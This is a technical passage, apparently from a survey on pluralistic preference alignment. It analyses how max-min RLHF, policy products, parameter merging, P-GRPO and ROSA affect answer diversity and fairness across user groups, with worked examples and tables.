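A max-min policy is thus the policy that ordinary training would produce from a particular weighted average of the group rewards. Its only difference from ordinary training is that the weights depend on who is worst served rather than on group size. It has no built-in protection against collapse, because it magnifies gaps in that average by the same exponential factor that Slocum and colleagues showed turns a modest majority into near-certainty.

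That difference can still matter for variety. In the four-answer example, group A values answers a, b, c and d at 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, and group B values them at 0, 0, 0.8 and 1. Because the groups' values mirror each other, the max-min weights are 0.5 each, and the averaged rewards are 0.5, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.5. At β = 0.01, b and c almost vanish, while a and d each get about half of the probability, which gives 1 bit of variety. The shared policy weighted by group size instead gives everyone answer a.

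The conditional policies had nearly as much variety, all of it from differences between users, and gave both groups a reward of 1. Max-min gives each group only 0.5, because half of the answers each person gets are worthless to them.

Max-min training can also raise the probability of an answer that the reference model rarely gives. Under an ordinary reward, two equally good answers keep the odds they had in the reference model. If the reference model gave answer a 19 times as often as answer d, group B would start out worse served, and max-min would produce an even split between the answers by moving the group weights to about 0.485 and 0.515.

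### One acceptable compromise is enough to end the variety

Now add a fifth answer, e, which is worth 0.6 to both groups. Its averaged reward is 0.6, compared with 0.5 for a and d. At β = 0.01, this difference makes e about 22,000 times as likely as either of them, so nearly everyone gets e:

| Answers available | Policy at β = 0.01 | Within users, bits | Between users, bits | Reward, A | Reward, B |
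|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a to d | Shared, weighted 60/40 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| a to d | Conditional | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a to d | Max-min | 1.00 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| a to e | Shared, weighted 60/40 | 1.00 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| a to e | Conditional | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| a to e | Max-min | 0.00 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

With the fifth answer, e, included, max-min produces less varied output than the shared policy it was meant to improve on. The shared policy splits evenly between a and e because they happen to have the same weighted average. The conditional policies don't change, because each group still prefers another answer to e.

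Under the max-min objective, the less varied policy is better because it raises both groups' rewards from 0.5 to 0.6. For example, a neutral message of sympathy may be a fairly good reply to "I'm struggling with a loss" for religious and secular users alike. The max-min policy then sends it to everyone, so nobody gets the reply they would like best.

Park, Byeon and colleagues (2024) analyse a similar case in *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*. Three actions give two objectives rewards of (3, 0), (0, 3) and (1, 1). The best policy chooses between the first two actions with equal probability, which gives each objective 1.5 on average, and never chooses the third. If the third action gave (2, 2), the best policy would always choose it.

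The more groups there are, the more easily a mediocre compromise can displace all their favourites. With two groups, e takes over if it is worth noticeably more than 0.5 to each. Suppose instead that there are eight groups, each with its own favourite answer that is worth 1 to that group and nothing to the others. An even mixture of the favourites then gives each group only 0.125, and at β = 0.01, a bland answer worth 0.2 to everyone would get 99.6% of the probability.

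A stronger KL penalty reduces this effect. At β = 0.1 in the five-answer example, e gets about half of the probability and the policy has 1.92 bits of entropy. But a penalty that strong makes the policy more varied with or without max-min.

Max-min therefore doesn't remove the bias toward broadly acceptable answers that Halpern and colleagues find in ordinary single-reward training. In the GPT-2 experiment, the result that counted as success was a compromise, which was possible because a review can easily be both short and positive.

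Max-min can also collapse when no compromise exists, by favoring different groups on different prompts. This is possible because the objective averages each group's reward over all prompts before comparing groups. Suppose two prompts are equally common. On the first, group A values answer a at 1 and group B values answer d at 0.9. On the second, A values a at 0.9 and B values d at 1. With equal weights and β = 0.01, the policy answers a 99.3% of the time on the first prompt and d 99.3% of the time on the second, which leaves only 0.06 bits of variety per prompt. Both groups get an average reward of 0.50, more than the 0.475 they would get from an even split on each prompt. Max-min therefore keeps several output modes only where no acceptable compromise exists, and even then the weighted rewards of those modes have to be nearly equal.

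### Whether training settles on the mixture

The optimal policy splits its answers evenly between a and d, but training may not end at that policy. The training loop updates the policy for one group at a time. If each update ran to completion at β = 0.01, the policy would give everyone a, then everyone d, then a again. The answers would be evenly split when averaged over the rounds, but the developer releases only the policy from the last round. PPO takes smaller steps, so the swings should be smaller.

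Finding the right weights first doesn't solve this. Park and colleagues show that the correct weights in their example are one half each, which gives the first two actions equal weighted rewards. An algorithm that maximizes the weighted sum may then choose either one every time, leaving one objective with nothing. They add an entropy bonus, which makes the even mixture the unique solution. The KL penalty has the same effect in MaxMin-RLHF, but the effect is weak when β is low. In the four-answer example at β = 0.01, changing the weights from 0.5 each to 0.51 and 0.49 produces a split of 88% to 12%.

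Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) study this kind of instability in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*. They maximize some rewards while keeping others, such as safety, above a minimum. This problem resembles max-min aggregation because the policy maximizes an expression that a set of weights minimizes. In the simplest problem of this type, updating both sides at once makes the pair spiral away from the solution. Standard methods guarantee only that the average over all steps approaches the solution.

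To fix this, they predict the next gradient and use it to correct each update. They prove that the final policy then converges if training can choose any distribution over answers. For a neural network, they prove only that it ends up near the solution. The proof covers constrained training, not MaxMin-RLHF. *The Theorems of Dr. David Blackwell and Their Contributions to Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly cautions that convergence arguments from game theory assume a convex problem and exact best responses, neither of which holds when training a large neural network.

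Some evidence suggests that max-min training falls short of its goal in practice. Wang, Gui and colleagues used several methods to train Qwen 2.5-7B to be helpful, harmless and humorous, and measured each result's win rate against the original model on all three goals. At β = 0.5, MaxMin-RLHF's lowest win rate was 46.1%, compared with 50.0% for averaging the parameters of three separately trained models and 53.1% for the team's own method, which mixes the answer probabilities of such models. At β = 0.1, the three figures were 44.6%, 44.8% and 46.3%. This isn't a clean test of the max-min loop, because MaxMin-RLHF used different reward models from the ones implied by the other two methods, and GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 judged the answers.

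### Groups that are hard to please or hard to measure

Max-min training compares rewards between groups. Bradley-Terry reward models don't support this comparison, because adding a constant to all of a group's rewards changes none of the predicted preferences. The constant can, however, change the max-min policy completely. In the four-answer example, if 1 is subtracted from every reward of group B, its rewards are all at most 0, while group A's are all at least 0. Group B is then always the worst served, and at β = 0.01 everyone gets d.

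Wang, Gui and colleagues warn that a reward that is lower than the others for every answer will dominate in this way. They subtract β·log E[exp(r_u(y)/β)] from each group's rewards, averaging over the reference model's answers. The best achievable value of F_u is then zero for every group, so the max-min policy is the one with the smallest worst-case alignment gap.

The constant no longer matters after this correction, but the scale still does. If group A's original rewards were twice as large, plain max-min at a low β would give everyone group A's favourite, *a*, about a third of the time, because group A would need it less often to reach the same average. The corrected version would give everyone *a* about two thirds of the time, because group A would lose twice as much whenever it didn't get *a*. A developer has to decide which result is fair, because the comparisons don't determine that.

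A group can also lose nearly all its influence. In the test with three objectives at β = 0.1, the weight on humour fell to almost zero because the policy trained to be harmless already scored well on humour. The same could happen to a group that finds other groups' preferred answers acceptable, and its reward would then do little to favour the answers it likes best.

Small groups present a different problem, because the policy may depend mostly on the reward that the developer has measured worst. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) examine this in *SharedRep-RLHF*. Their alternative learns a set of features from everyone's comparisons and then a few weights for each group, so a small group needs less data of its own. It also penalizes answers whose reward is uncertain. They tested both methods on film reviews, where the minority wanted positive and short ones, and on school mathematics problems,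 where the minority wanted detailed, question-led explanations. The table gives the minority's average score:

| Minority share | Reviews, MaxMin-RLHF | Reviews, SharedRep | Mathematics, MaxMin-RLHF | Mathematics, SharedRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.590 | 0.687 | 0.239 | 0.310 |
| 5% | 0.628 | 0.690 | 0.137 | 0.288 |
| 10% | 0.647 | 0.706 | 0.194 | 0.293 |
| 15% | not tested | not tested | 0.317 | 0.277 |
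| 20% | 0.673 | 0.725 | 0.296 | 0.270 |

Max-min training with the true rewards scored 0.808 on reviews and 0.415 on mathematics, so errors in the learned rewards lowered the minority's score considerably in every case. On reviews, MaxMin-RLHF did worse as the minority shrank, even though it was designed for small minorities. On mathematics, SharedRep did much better than MaxMin-RLHF up to a 10% minority share and slightly worse above it, and MaxMin-RLHF scored lowest at 5%, not 1%. Chance differences between training runs may explain part of the mathematics pattern.

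### Protecting the worst group without giving everyone the same answers

Max-min training favors compromises because every group has to share one distribution over answers. *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) avoids that restriction by adding the user's group to the prompt. The model can then answer each group differently, which allows variety between users.

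Ramesh and colleagues adapt DPO to minimize the loss of the group whose preferences the model fits worst, instead of the average loss. After sampling a comparison, their method multiplies the weight of the group it came from by the exponential of the loss, scaled so that small groups are not at a disadvantage. It then rescales all the weights to add up to one and updates the model in proportion to that group's weight. They prove that the model's parameters, averaged over training, approach the optimum, but only for convex losses, such as those that arise when training changes just the last layer.

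If the model is flexible enough to learn a separate policy for each label, the weights don't change what it should learn. The best policy for a group is still the one that its own reward implies, a fact that Ramesh and colleagues use in one of their proofs. Each group's policy can therefore collapse as sharply as under ordinary DPO. The weights matter when the model has limited capacity or data, because they determine which group's preferences it fits most closely.

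Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that DPO tends to produce policies that always give the preferred answer. They also offer a version with a squared loss, which has a finite target. When the same answer always wins a pair, the target multiplies its odds over the other answer by exp(1/(2β)). That factor is about 148 at β = 0.1, so the other answer remains possible but rarely appears.

They tested this version with Gemma-2B, a 2-billion-parameter model, on survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. The method reduced the loss for the country it fitted worst and narrowed the differences in loss between countries. But each training comparison marked a country's most popular answer as preferred over another answer chosen at random. An opinion held by 51% of a country's respondents was therefore always preferred, as if everyone there had agreed. The method can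 preserve differences between countries, but this training data had removed most of the disagreement within each one.

*Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) also combines a worst-case objective with a model that takes preferences as input. A single model that comes close to the best possible policy for every preference is also close to optimal in the worst case. But a model can be optimal in the worst case and still serve other preferences less well than it could.

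Worst-case training can also lower average performance. Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their objective may be too conservative. They propose a parameter that balances the worst group's performance against the average, but leave open how to set it. They also report no significant advantage over ordinary methods when groups are equally large and equally hard to learn.

In *Projection Optimization*, Xiong and Singh (2025) describe a range of rules between the weighted average and max-min. They combine rewards as (Σ_u α_u R_u^p)^(1/p), where R_u is group u's expected reward minus the KL penalty and α_u is its weight. Setting p = 1 gives the ordinary weighted average, and the limit p → −∞ gives max-min. For other values of p, they solve a series of weighted-average problems, which existing methods can handle.

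As p approaches 0, the formula becomes a weighted geometric mean. With weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and no KL penalty, the best policy in the four-answer example gives answer a 60% of the time and answer d 40% of the time, matching the sizes of the two groups. If the compromise worth 0.6 to both groups were added, the best policy would still give only that answer instead of the mixture.

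## From several rewards to the answers people receive

Max-min aggregation combines every group's reward into one objective. A developer can instead train a separate policy on each reward and decide later how to combine the results. The method chosen greatly affects variety. With the same two rewards, one method yields both coffee and tea, while another gives everybody coffee.

### Separate policies, or one policy that takes z

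The most direct design is to train a separate policy for each reward, so K rewards need K training runs and K stored models. In their robot simulations, Poddar and colleagues instead trained a single policy that takes the user variable z as input. During training, they drew z from the prior and scored the policy's actions with the reward for that z. If the policy is flexible enough, it has the same optimum for each z as a policy trained only on that z's reward, so it collapses just as sharply for each user. Like a reward model, it can also fail by learning to ignore z.

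*Personalized Soups* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2023) compared one design of each kind. It used three pairs of opposed preferences, such as friendly or unfriendly, which Chakraborty and colleagues later adopted for max-min training. Each simulated user has one preference from each pair, so there are eight possible combinations. Prompted-MORL trains a single policy that is given the user's combination in its prompt. The other design trains six policies, one per preference, and averages the parameters of the three that a user asks for. With ten pairs, the second design would need 20 policies, while Prompted-MORL would have to learn 1,024 combinations.

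GPT-4 preferred the merged policies to Prompted-MORL in 53.0% of comparisons that had a winner, while human raters preferred Prompted-MORL in 56.2%. With only 50 prompts, neither design has a clear lead. Win rates also don't measure how varied the answers are, and the arithmetic of combining policies is more informative about that.

### Adding policies and multiplying them

Suppose policy k has weight w_k, and the weights add up to one. A system can draw a policy at random by weight and then sample an answer from it. The resulting distribution is a weighted sum:

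π(y) = Σ_k w_k π_k(y)

Or it can multiply the policies, with the weights as exponents:

π(y) ∝ Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k)

This combination is log-linear, because the logarithm of the product is a weighted sum of logarithms. Under the product, a single policy that almost never gives an answer can make it rare, even if the others give it often. When the probabilities are summed instead, an answer is common if any heavily weighted policy often gives it.

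If every policy is the optimum for its own reward, with the same β and reference model, π_k(y) is proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r_k(y)/β). Multiplying these expressions gives

Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k) ∝ π_ref(y)·exp(Σ_k w_k r_k(y)/β)

The right-hand side is the policy that ordinary training on the weighted average reward would produce. Wang, Gui and colleagues base their method, MPO, on this identity. The identity lets a developer change the weights without new reinforcement learning, but it also means that a product of personal policies is still a shared policy.

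In the example with four answers and two groups, group A (60% of users) likes a best and b almost as much, and group B likes d best and c almost as much. Matching each user to their group's policy, drawing a policy afresh for each request, and multiplying the two policies give these results:

| β | Method | Within users, bits | Between users, bits | Reward, A | Reward, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
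| 0.01 | Matched | 0.00 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | Random draw | 0.97 | 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 0.01 | Product | 0.00 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.1 | Matched | 0.53 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.1 | Random draw | 1.50 | 0 | 0.59 | 0.39 |
| 0.1 | Product | 1.36 | 0 | 0.83 | 0.12 |

At β = 0.01, the random draw gives answer a 60% of the time and answer d 40% of the time. The product gives answer a more than 99.99% of the time, because a has the highest weighted average reward. At β = 0.1, the two methods have similar entropies but keep different answers. The product gives group A's second choice, b, more often than group B's favourite, d, while the random draw gives d more often than b.

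The product can even produce an answer that the original policies would practically never give. This happens when answer e, the compromise worth 0.6 to both groups, is available again and the groups have equal weight. At β = 0.01, each group's own policy makes e about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸ times as likely as the group's favourite answer, but the product gives e almost every time, as max-min training did.

In this example, the product also depends on how each policy ranks answers that it almost never gives, and a policy trained on its own samples gets almost no feedback on those answers. In practice, the product of sharply peaked policies may therefore differ considerably from the one the formula gives.

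### Choosing the weights and the next word

To find the weights for the max-min version of MPO, Wang, Gui and colleagues minimize the average logarithm of Σ_y Π_k π_k(y)^(w_k), a sum that equals 1 when all the policies are identical and approaches 0 when they have no answers in common. Each step samples a prompt and several answers from the reference model, estimates how the sum changes with the weights, and adjusts the weights without changing the language models.

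In a test of MPO with helpful, harmless and humorous policies at β = 0.5, leaving out any one policy pushed the corresponding reward below that of the original model. However, MPO needs all the policies in memory, and adding a new objective means finding the weights again.

Language models write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so a system can't directly multiply the probabilities of all possible answers. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (2024) describes a simpler rule that multiplies the policies' probabilities for each possible next token and picks the token with the highest product. This is equivalent to adding the policies' weighted logits, the raw scores behind the probabilities. Because the rule always picks the top token, it produces the same answer every time for a given prompt and set of weights.

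Sampling from the product at each step would restore some variety, but the results differ from sampling from the product over whole answers. Suppose both policies start with "some" half the time and "plain" half the time. After "some", one almost always continues with "coffee" and the other with "tea", while after "plain" both continue with "water". Multiplying the probabilities of whole answers with equal weights gives water nearly every time. Multiplying them token by token gives water half the time and coffee and tea a quarter each, because the probabilities for the first word don't depend on how much the policies disagree about the second.

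### Averaging the parameters

Keeping several models loaded takes a lot of memory. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) avoid this by averaging the models' parameters. They fine-tune a separate copy of the same starting model on each reward, then combine the copies into a single model with parameters Σ_k w_k θ_k, where θ_k are the parameters of copy k and w_k is its weight. A user or developer can choose the weights after fine-tuning.

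It is not obvious why averaging the parameters of two neural networks should give a working network. Rame and colleagues propose that it works because fine-tuning moves the parameters only a short distance from a good shared starting point, and note that it fails for models trained from scratch. They test whether the merged model scores at least as high on every reward as the weighted average of the original models' scores.

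That weighted average is exactly what a random draw between the models would achieve. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model on summaries, question answering and film reviews, the merged models beat it. On news summaries, where one reward measured completeness and the other factual accuracy, merging gave nearly the same range of trade-offs as training a separate model for each of many weightings. In several of the other tasks, however, both rewards measured whether an answer was adequate, so a good answer could easily satisfy both. The tests don't show what happens when the answer one group likes best is worthless to another.

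Merging policies probably behaves more like multiplying them than like choosing one of them at random. When the parameters stay close to the starting point, the logits change roughly in proportion to the parameters. Averaging the parameters then roughly averages the logits, which amounts to multiplying the policies token by token. A merged model can therefore produce compromise answers that earn more reward than a random choice between the policies would, but these compromises can also replace the policies' separate modes.

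Merging also works reliably only within a limited range of weights. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) tested merging on 100 prompts with one direction for helpfulness and another for verbosity. With the helpfulness weight fixed at 1 and the verbosity weight rising to 5, some directly merged models suddenly became much less helpful. Users therefore can't reliably get more of a quality than any of the trained policies has by raising a weight.

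Merging can also restore variety if one of the models is the reference. Multiplying a trained policy with weight w by the reference with weight 1 − w gives π_ref(y)·exp(w·r(y)/β), which is the optimal policy for a KL coefficient of β/w. In the four-answer example, raising β from 0.1 to about 0.37 made each conditional policy as varied as the shared one. A weight of 0.27 on each trained policy would do the same without retraining. *Controlling the Diversity-Quality Trade-Off of LLMs by Merging Models* (2026) applies this kind of merging to models from before and after alignment.

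### One β for people with different reward scales

Raj found that some people spread their scores more widely than others. Using the same β for everyone then gives the people with wider spreads sharper policies. Rewards learned from comparisons have the same problem.

In a Bradley-Terry model, the size of a reward gap reflects how consistently someone chooses, not how much they care. Someone who picks coffee over tea 55% of the time gets a gap of 0.20, and someone who picks it 65% of the time gets 0.62. At β = 0.1, with a reference model that recommends both drinks equally often, the first person's policy recommends coffee 88% of the time and the second person's 99.8%. Yet the two may like coffee equally, and the first may have paid less attention to the questions. For someone who always picks coffee, no finite gap fits perfectly, so the learned gap depends on when training stops and on any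 penalty for large rewards.

Poddar and colleagues found that different values of z led to rewards of vastly different sizes, which makes it harder to train one policy for everyone. (Their illustration, rewards of 100 and 50 against rewards of 50 and 0, actually shows a different offset, which cancels out of the optimal policy.) Their solution replaces the raw reward with the average probability that this person would prefer the answer to others in the data:

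r̃(y, z) = average over y′ of σ(r(y, z) − r(y′, z))

Every rescaled reward lies between 0 and 1. If the reference model gives every answer the same probability, no answer can be more than exp(1/β) times as likely as another, or about 22,000 times at β = 0.1. This limit on sharpness is the same for every user's policy, but some policies are still less sharp than others, because a user who is nearly indifferent between answers still gets rewards that are close together.

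The rescaled gaps also depend on the comparison answers. Suppose a person's raw rewards are 3 for coffee, 2 for tea and −3 for each of eight drinks they dislike. With the raw rewards at β = 0.1, the policy recommends coffee more than 99.99% of the time. Rescaling each drink's reward against the other nine drinks gives coffee 0.97 and tea 0.91, since both beat the disliked drinks almost every time. At the same β, the policy then recommends coffee 62% of the time and tea 36%. Most of this extra variety comes from the rewards being smaller, because the raw rewards with β = 1 would give 72% and 27%. A developer who rescales rewards therefore has to choose β again.

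In a simulated maze where different users wanted an agent to reach different places, the agent succeeded more often with the rescaled rewards than with the raw ones. Dividing each person's rewards by their average worked very badly, perhaps because the offset is arbitrary and the average can be close to zero. Poddar and colleagues tested the rescaling only in simulated control tasks, not on a language model.

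Two other findings point to the same problem. Jang and colleagues got better results with one reward model that read the preference in its prompt than with separate reward models, and they suspect that the separate models' scores were hard to put on a common scale. *MixDPO* (Imai, Heydari and colleagues, 2026) adapts DPO so that the strength of preference can vary across training examples. This raised its overall alignment measure by 11.2 points on a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the gains were largest where preference strength seemed to vary most.

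### Measuring rewards against a group's own history

The reinforcement learning algorithm can rescale rewards too. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is a widely used algorithm in which "group" means several answers to the same prompt, not several people. It scores each answer by its advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If the sampled answers fall into only two kinds, dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the reward gap. A user's slight preference for coffee over tea then pushes the policy toward coffee as hard as a strong preference would.

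Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, argue that this normalization favours dominant preferences because rarer or noisier ones contribute weaker signals. Their version, P-GRPO, keeps a running mean and standard deviation of all past rewards for each cluster of users and uses them to normalize the reward for each new answer. Doubling all of a cluster's rewards still has no effect, but a small difference in reward between answers now changes the model only slightly if that cluster's rewards usually vary more. In principle, this could preserve variety on prompts where users have only mild preferences.

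Their worked example uses rewards of 0 or 1. If a share p of a cluster's answers earns a 1, the average size of the advantage is 2√(p(1 − p)). That is 1.0 for a cluster with a 50% success rate but 0.6 for one at 10% or 90%, so clusters that are very hard or very easy to please have less influence even when all clusters are the same size. P-GRPO, which Wang, Peters and colleagues present as the correction, gives the same averages when the historical mean is p and the historical standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)).

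P-GRPO does help when only a few answers are sampled per prompt. With four answers per prompt and a cluster whose success rate is 10%, all the rewards are identical 66% of the time, and GRPO learns nothing from those answers. The average size of the advantage under GRPO is 0.30 for this cluster, compared with 0.81 for one with a 50% success rate. P-GRPO raises these averages to 0.60 and 1.00, which narrows the relative difference but doesn't remove it.

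The main test asked an 8-billion-parameter model to predict which of four films a person would watch next, with users sorted into ten clusters by age, gender and occupation. P-GRPO was more accurate than GRPO, by 2.0 percentage points in one comparison (65.8% against 63.8%) and 3.8 in another:

| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best- and worst-served clusters |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
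| GRPO normalized by cluster within each batch | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| VPL | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

The gap between clusters barely changed, so the benefit was mostly higher overall accuracy rather than a larger gain for the worst-served users. VPL was nearly as accurate on average, but its accuracy was much less even. Assigning people to clusters at random removed P-GRPO's advantage, which suggests that the clusters reflected real differences in people's tastes.

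P-GRPO also improved generated reviews and music descriptions on most measures, and another language model preferred its texts to GRPO's in every cluster. These tasks rewarded similarity to one reference text, so a second review that suited the person equally well but used different words would have scored lower. Success on such a reward is therefore weak evidence that each user still gets varied answers.

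### Showing, matching or drawing

A developer with several policies has to decide who gets which. Halpern and colleagues, whose calibrated ensembles contain several weighted reward functions, describe three ways to deploy the resulting policies.

The first approach is to query every policy and show the user a slate of answers. In the four-answer example at β = 0.01, every user sees both modes, a and d. The entropy of the system's output is still zero, because the slate is the same every time. The developer can also condense the answers into one consensus statement, but this brings back the problem of giving everyone a single compromise.

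The second gives each user the one policy that matches their declared preference. With K policies, this adds at most log₂ K bits of variety between users, but each person sees only the variety within their own policy.

The third draws a policy at random, according to the weights, for each request. Anyone who asks repeatedly gets a mixture of everyone's answers, so all the variety is within each user's answers. Halpern and colleagues recommend this for creative work and recommendations. If the system instead draws a policy once per person and keeps it, the overall mix of answers across the population is the same, but each person always gets the same policy, chosen without regard to their taste.

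A slate and a random draw need no information about the user, so they work the same way for new users as for anyone else. Matching has to start with a guess about what a new user prefers. In the example, giving every newcomer the majority's policy yields an average reward of 0.60, but members of group B get nothing they value. A random draw averages 0.52 and gives everyone some chance of a good answer. A slate always includes the newcomer's favourite, but this only helps if they are willing to read the slate.

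When a user's choices contain no information, VPL's average accuracy at predicting preferences falls to that of a shared reward model. But a policy conditioned on a badly inferred z can still strongly favour the wrong kind of answer for a particular person. In Wang, Gui and colleagues' experiment at β = 0.1, the policy trained to be helpful won only 39.1% of comparisons with the original model on humour, so someone who wanted jokes would have been better off with the original, unpersonalized model.

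A wrong match can also be hard to correct. A tea drinker who sees only coffee recommendations can't choose tea, so the system gets no comparison that would reveal the mistake. Starting with a slate avoids this, because the user's pick is a comparison between the policies. The system could then move gradually from showing slates to matching.

### The echo-chamber objection

Answers that perfectly match each person's preferences may still be undesirable. Halpern and colleagues, drawing on a 2023 paper by Kirk and colleagues about the risks of personalization, warn that tailoring answers to individuals can reinforce biases, create echo chambers and increase polarization. Wang, Peters and colleagues add that people could lose a shared base of information, and that bad actors could aim misinformation at individual weaknesses. They recommend letting users see which cluster they are in, change it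 or opt out, and keeping answers consistent for everyone on matters such as facts and safety.

Halpern and colleagues respond by using a small ensemble, so that many people share each policy. This limits how narrowly the system tailors its answers, but it doesn't prevent echo chambers. In the four-answer example, matching people to just two policies separates the groups almost completely. Two large echo chambers may even be more polarizing than many small, overlapping ones. Whether people see other views depends on how the system deploys the ensemble. A slate includes other views in every response, while a random draw shows them over repeated requests but often gives people something they don't want. Keeping the ensemble small helps here mainly by keeping the slate short enough to read.

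The right choice probably depends on the question. Matching makes sense for tone, length or a choice of drink, where hearing the other side has little value. The case for a slate is much stronger for political advice. On highly contested topics, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer than mirroring the population, but they caution that an apparently neutral answer can be framed in a biased way.

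### When personalized models keep writers distinct

The objection concerns what people hear, but personalized models may also affect how people write. For writing, the concern is instead that a shared model could make everyone sound alike. Thejaswi and colleagues worked out when personalization prevents this.

In their mathematical model, each writer i has a preferred style r_i, a current style p_i and a personal language model with style q_i. All of these are probability distributions over features such as word choices and sentence structures. The writer repeatedly moves toward a blend of r_i and q_i, where c is the weight on the model's style. The personal model moves toward a blend of the writer's own text, with weight ρ, and the population's average text p̄, with weight 1 − ρ. If c is the same for everyone and below 1, the styles settle where

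p_i = (1 − c)·r_i + c·q_i and q_i = ρ·p_i + (1 − ρ)·p̄

Substituting the second equation into the first, and subtracting the result for another writer j, gives

p_i − p_j = [(1 − c)/(1 − ρc)]·(r_i − r_j)

Personalization preserves variety only under three conditions. The writers must have different preferred styles to begin with, because personalization can't create differences. They must keep some attachment to those styles, so c must be below 1. Each personal model must also learn at least partly from its own writer's text, because if ρ = 0, all the models converge to the same average style.

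Suppose the writers rely heavily on their models, with c = 0.8. A shared model preserves 20% of the original difference between any two writers. Personal models preserve 33% if half of their feedback comes from their own writer, 71% if 90% does, and all of it if all the feedback does (ρ = 1). In simulations with 100 writers, where c varied from person to person, the average divergence between writers rose from 0.057 at ρ = 0 to 0.171 at ρ = 1.

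These results assume that a personal model imitates its writer's whole range of styles. Reward training at a low β would instead concentrate on the writer's favourites. Suppose a writer would naturally use one phrase 60% of the time and an alternative 40%, but their personal model always suggests the first. With c = 0.8, the writer ends up using the first phrase 0.2 × 60% + 0.8 × 100% = 92% of the time. Writers with different favourite phrases would still be easy to tell apart, but each would become more repetitive.

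## Training objectives that make one model cover several rewards

Drawing a policy at random for each request gives everyone a mixture of answers, but it requires a separate policy for each reward. Several methods from 2026 train a single policy to produce varied answers. Most score several answers together, because scoring one answer at a time against randomly chosen rewards doesn't preserve variety.

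### Why random rewards are not enough

Suppose a developer draws a reward function at random for each training example. With 60% probability it gives 1 for coffee and 0 for tea, and otherwise it does the opposite. The policy doesn't know which reward function applies, so its expected reward is

E_R E_y[R(y)] = E_y[E_R R(y)]

The order of the two averages makes no difference, so training on random rewards has the same objective as training on their average, which is 0.6 for coffee and 0.4 for tea. A policy that recommends coffee with probability p gets an average reward of 0.4 + 0.2p, which is highest when it always recommends coffee. If the two reward functions are equally likely, every p gives an average reward of 0.5, so nothing in the objective stops the policy from drifting to a single drink.

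Opposed rewards can also cancel completely. In *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026) trained a small transformer to output five whole numbers after a prompt of three whole numbers. One reward function gave 1 if all the outputs had the same parity (odd or even) as the last number in the prompt, and −1 if they all had the opposite parity. The other reward function had the signs reversed. The two rewards averaged to zero for every answer, so ordinary training did not improve the model.

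### Crediting each reward with its best answer

GX-Chen and colleagues' alternative is called Randomized Objectives, Set Actions (ROSA). It samples n answers y_1, …, y_n to a prompt and scores the set by the best answer for each reward function:

J(π) = E_{y_1,…,y_n} E_R [max_i R(y_i)]

A set containing both coffee and tea scores well on both reward functions, even though neither drink does so alone. With m equally likely reward functions, the method estimates the gradient as

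(1/m) Σ_k Σ_i [max_j R_k(y_j) − max_{j≠i} R_k(y_j)] · ∇ log π(y_i)

The bracket is the credit that answer i gets from reward function k, which is how much the best score would fall without that answer. The last factor is the change in the model's parameters that makes the answer more likely. Subtracting the second maximum reduces noise without changing the average gradient.

Take two samples and two equally likely reward functions, one for coffee and one for tea. If the policy recommends coffee with probability p and tea otherwise, the samples differ with probability 2p(1 − p). A set with both drinks scores 1, and a set with only one scores ½, so

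J = ½ + p(1 − p)

This is 0.50 if the policy always recommends coffee, 0.59 at 90% coffee, and 0.75 at an even split, which is the maximum.

If both samples are coffee, neither earns credit, because removing one leaves the other. If one is coffee and the other tea, each earns 1 from its own reward function, or ½ after averaging. The update then pushes equally on both log-probabilities, which favours the rarer drink because the probabilities must add up to one and the common drink has little room to rise. If the model answers coffee 90% of the time, the update shifts it toward tea.

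However, only 18% of pairs contain both drinks at that point, and only 0.2% do when coffee reaches 99.9%. ROSA should therefore be much better at preserving variety than at restoring it after a collapse.

### What the theorem guarantees

Suppose there are m equally likely reward functions, each giving 1 to its own distinct answer and 0 to everything else. GX-Chen and colleagues prove that, for any n of at least 2, the unique optimal policy is the even split, which gives each of the m answers with probability 1/m.

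If answer i has probability p_i, at least one of the n samples contains it with probability 1 − (1 − p_i)^n, so the objective is

J = (1/m) Σ_i [1 − (1 − p_i)^n]

Raising p_i increases J at a rate of (n/m)(1 − p_i)^(n−1). This rate falls as the answer becomes more common, so moving probability from a more common good answer to a rarer one increases J until all good answers are equally common.

Both parts of the method are necessary. With a single reward function that gave 1 to coffee and 1 to tea, any mixture of the two would score the same, however many samples the set contained. GX-Chen and colleagues prove a similar result when the maximum is replaced by any set score that rises with the number of successful answers, but by less for each additional one.

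The theorem leaves out the KL penalty. Suppose the reference model recommends coffee 95% of the time and tea 5%. If we add the usual penalty to the two-sample example, the best policy recommends coffee 62% of the time at β = 0.1 and 51% at β = 0.01. A single reward that scored both drinks equally would leave coffee at 95% in both cases.

Unequal groups are more complicated. If reward function i has probability α_i, the optimal policy keeps the best answers of the k most probable reward functions, with

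p_i = 1 − (k − 1)·α_i^(−1/(n−1)) / Σ_j α_j^(−1/(n−1))

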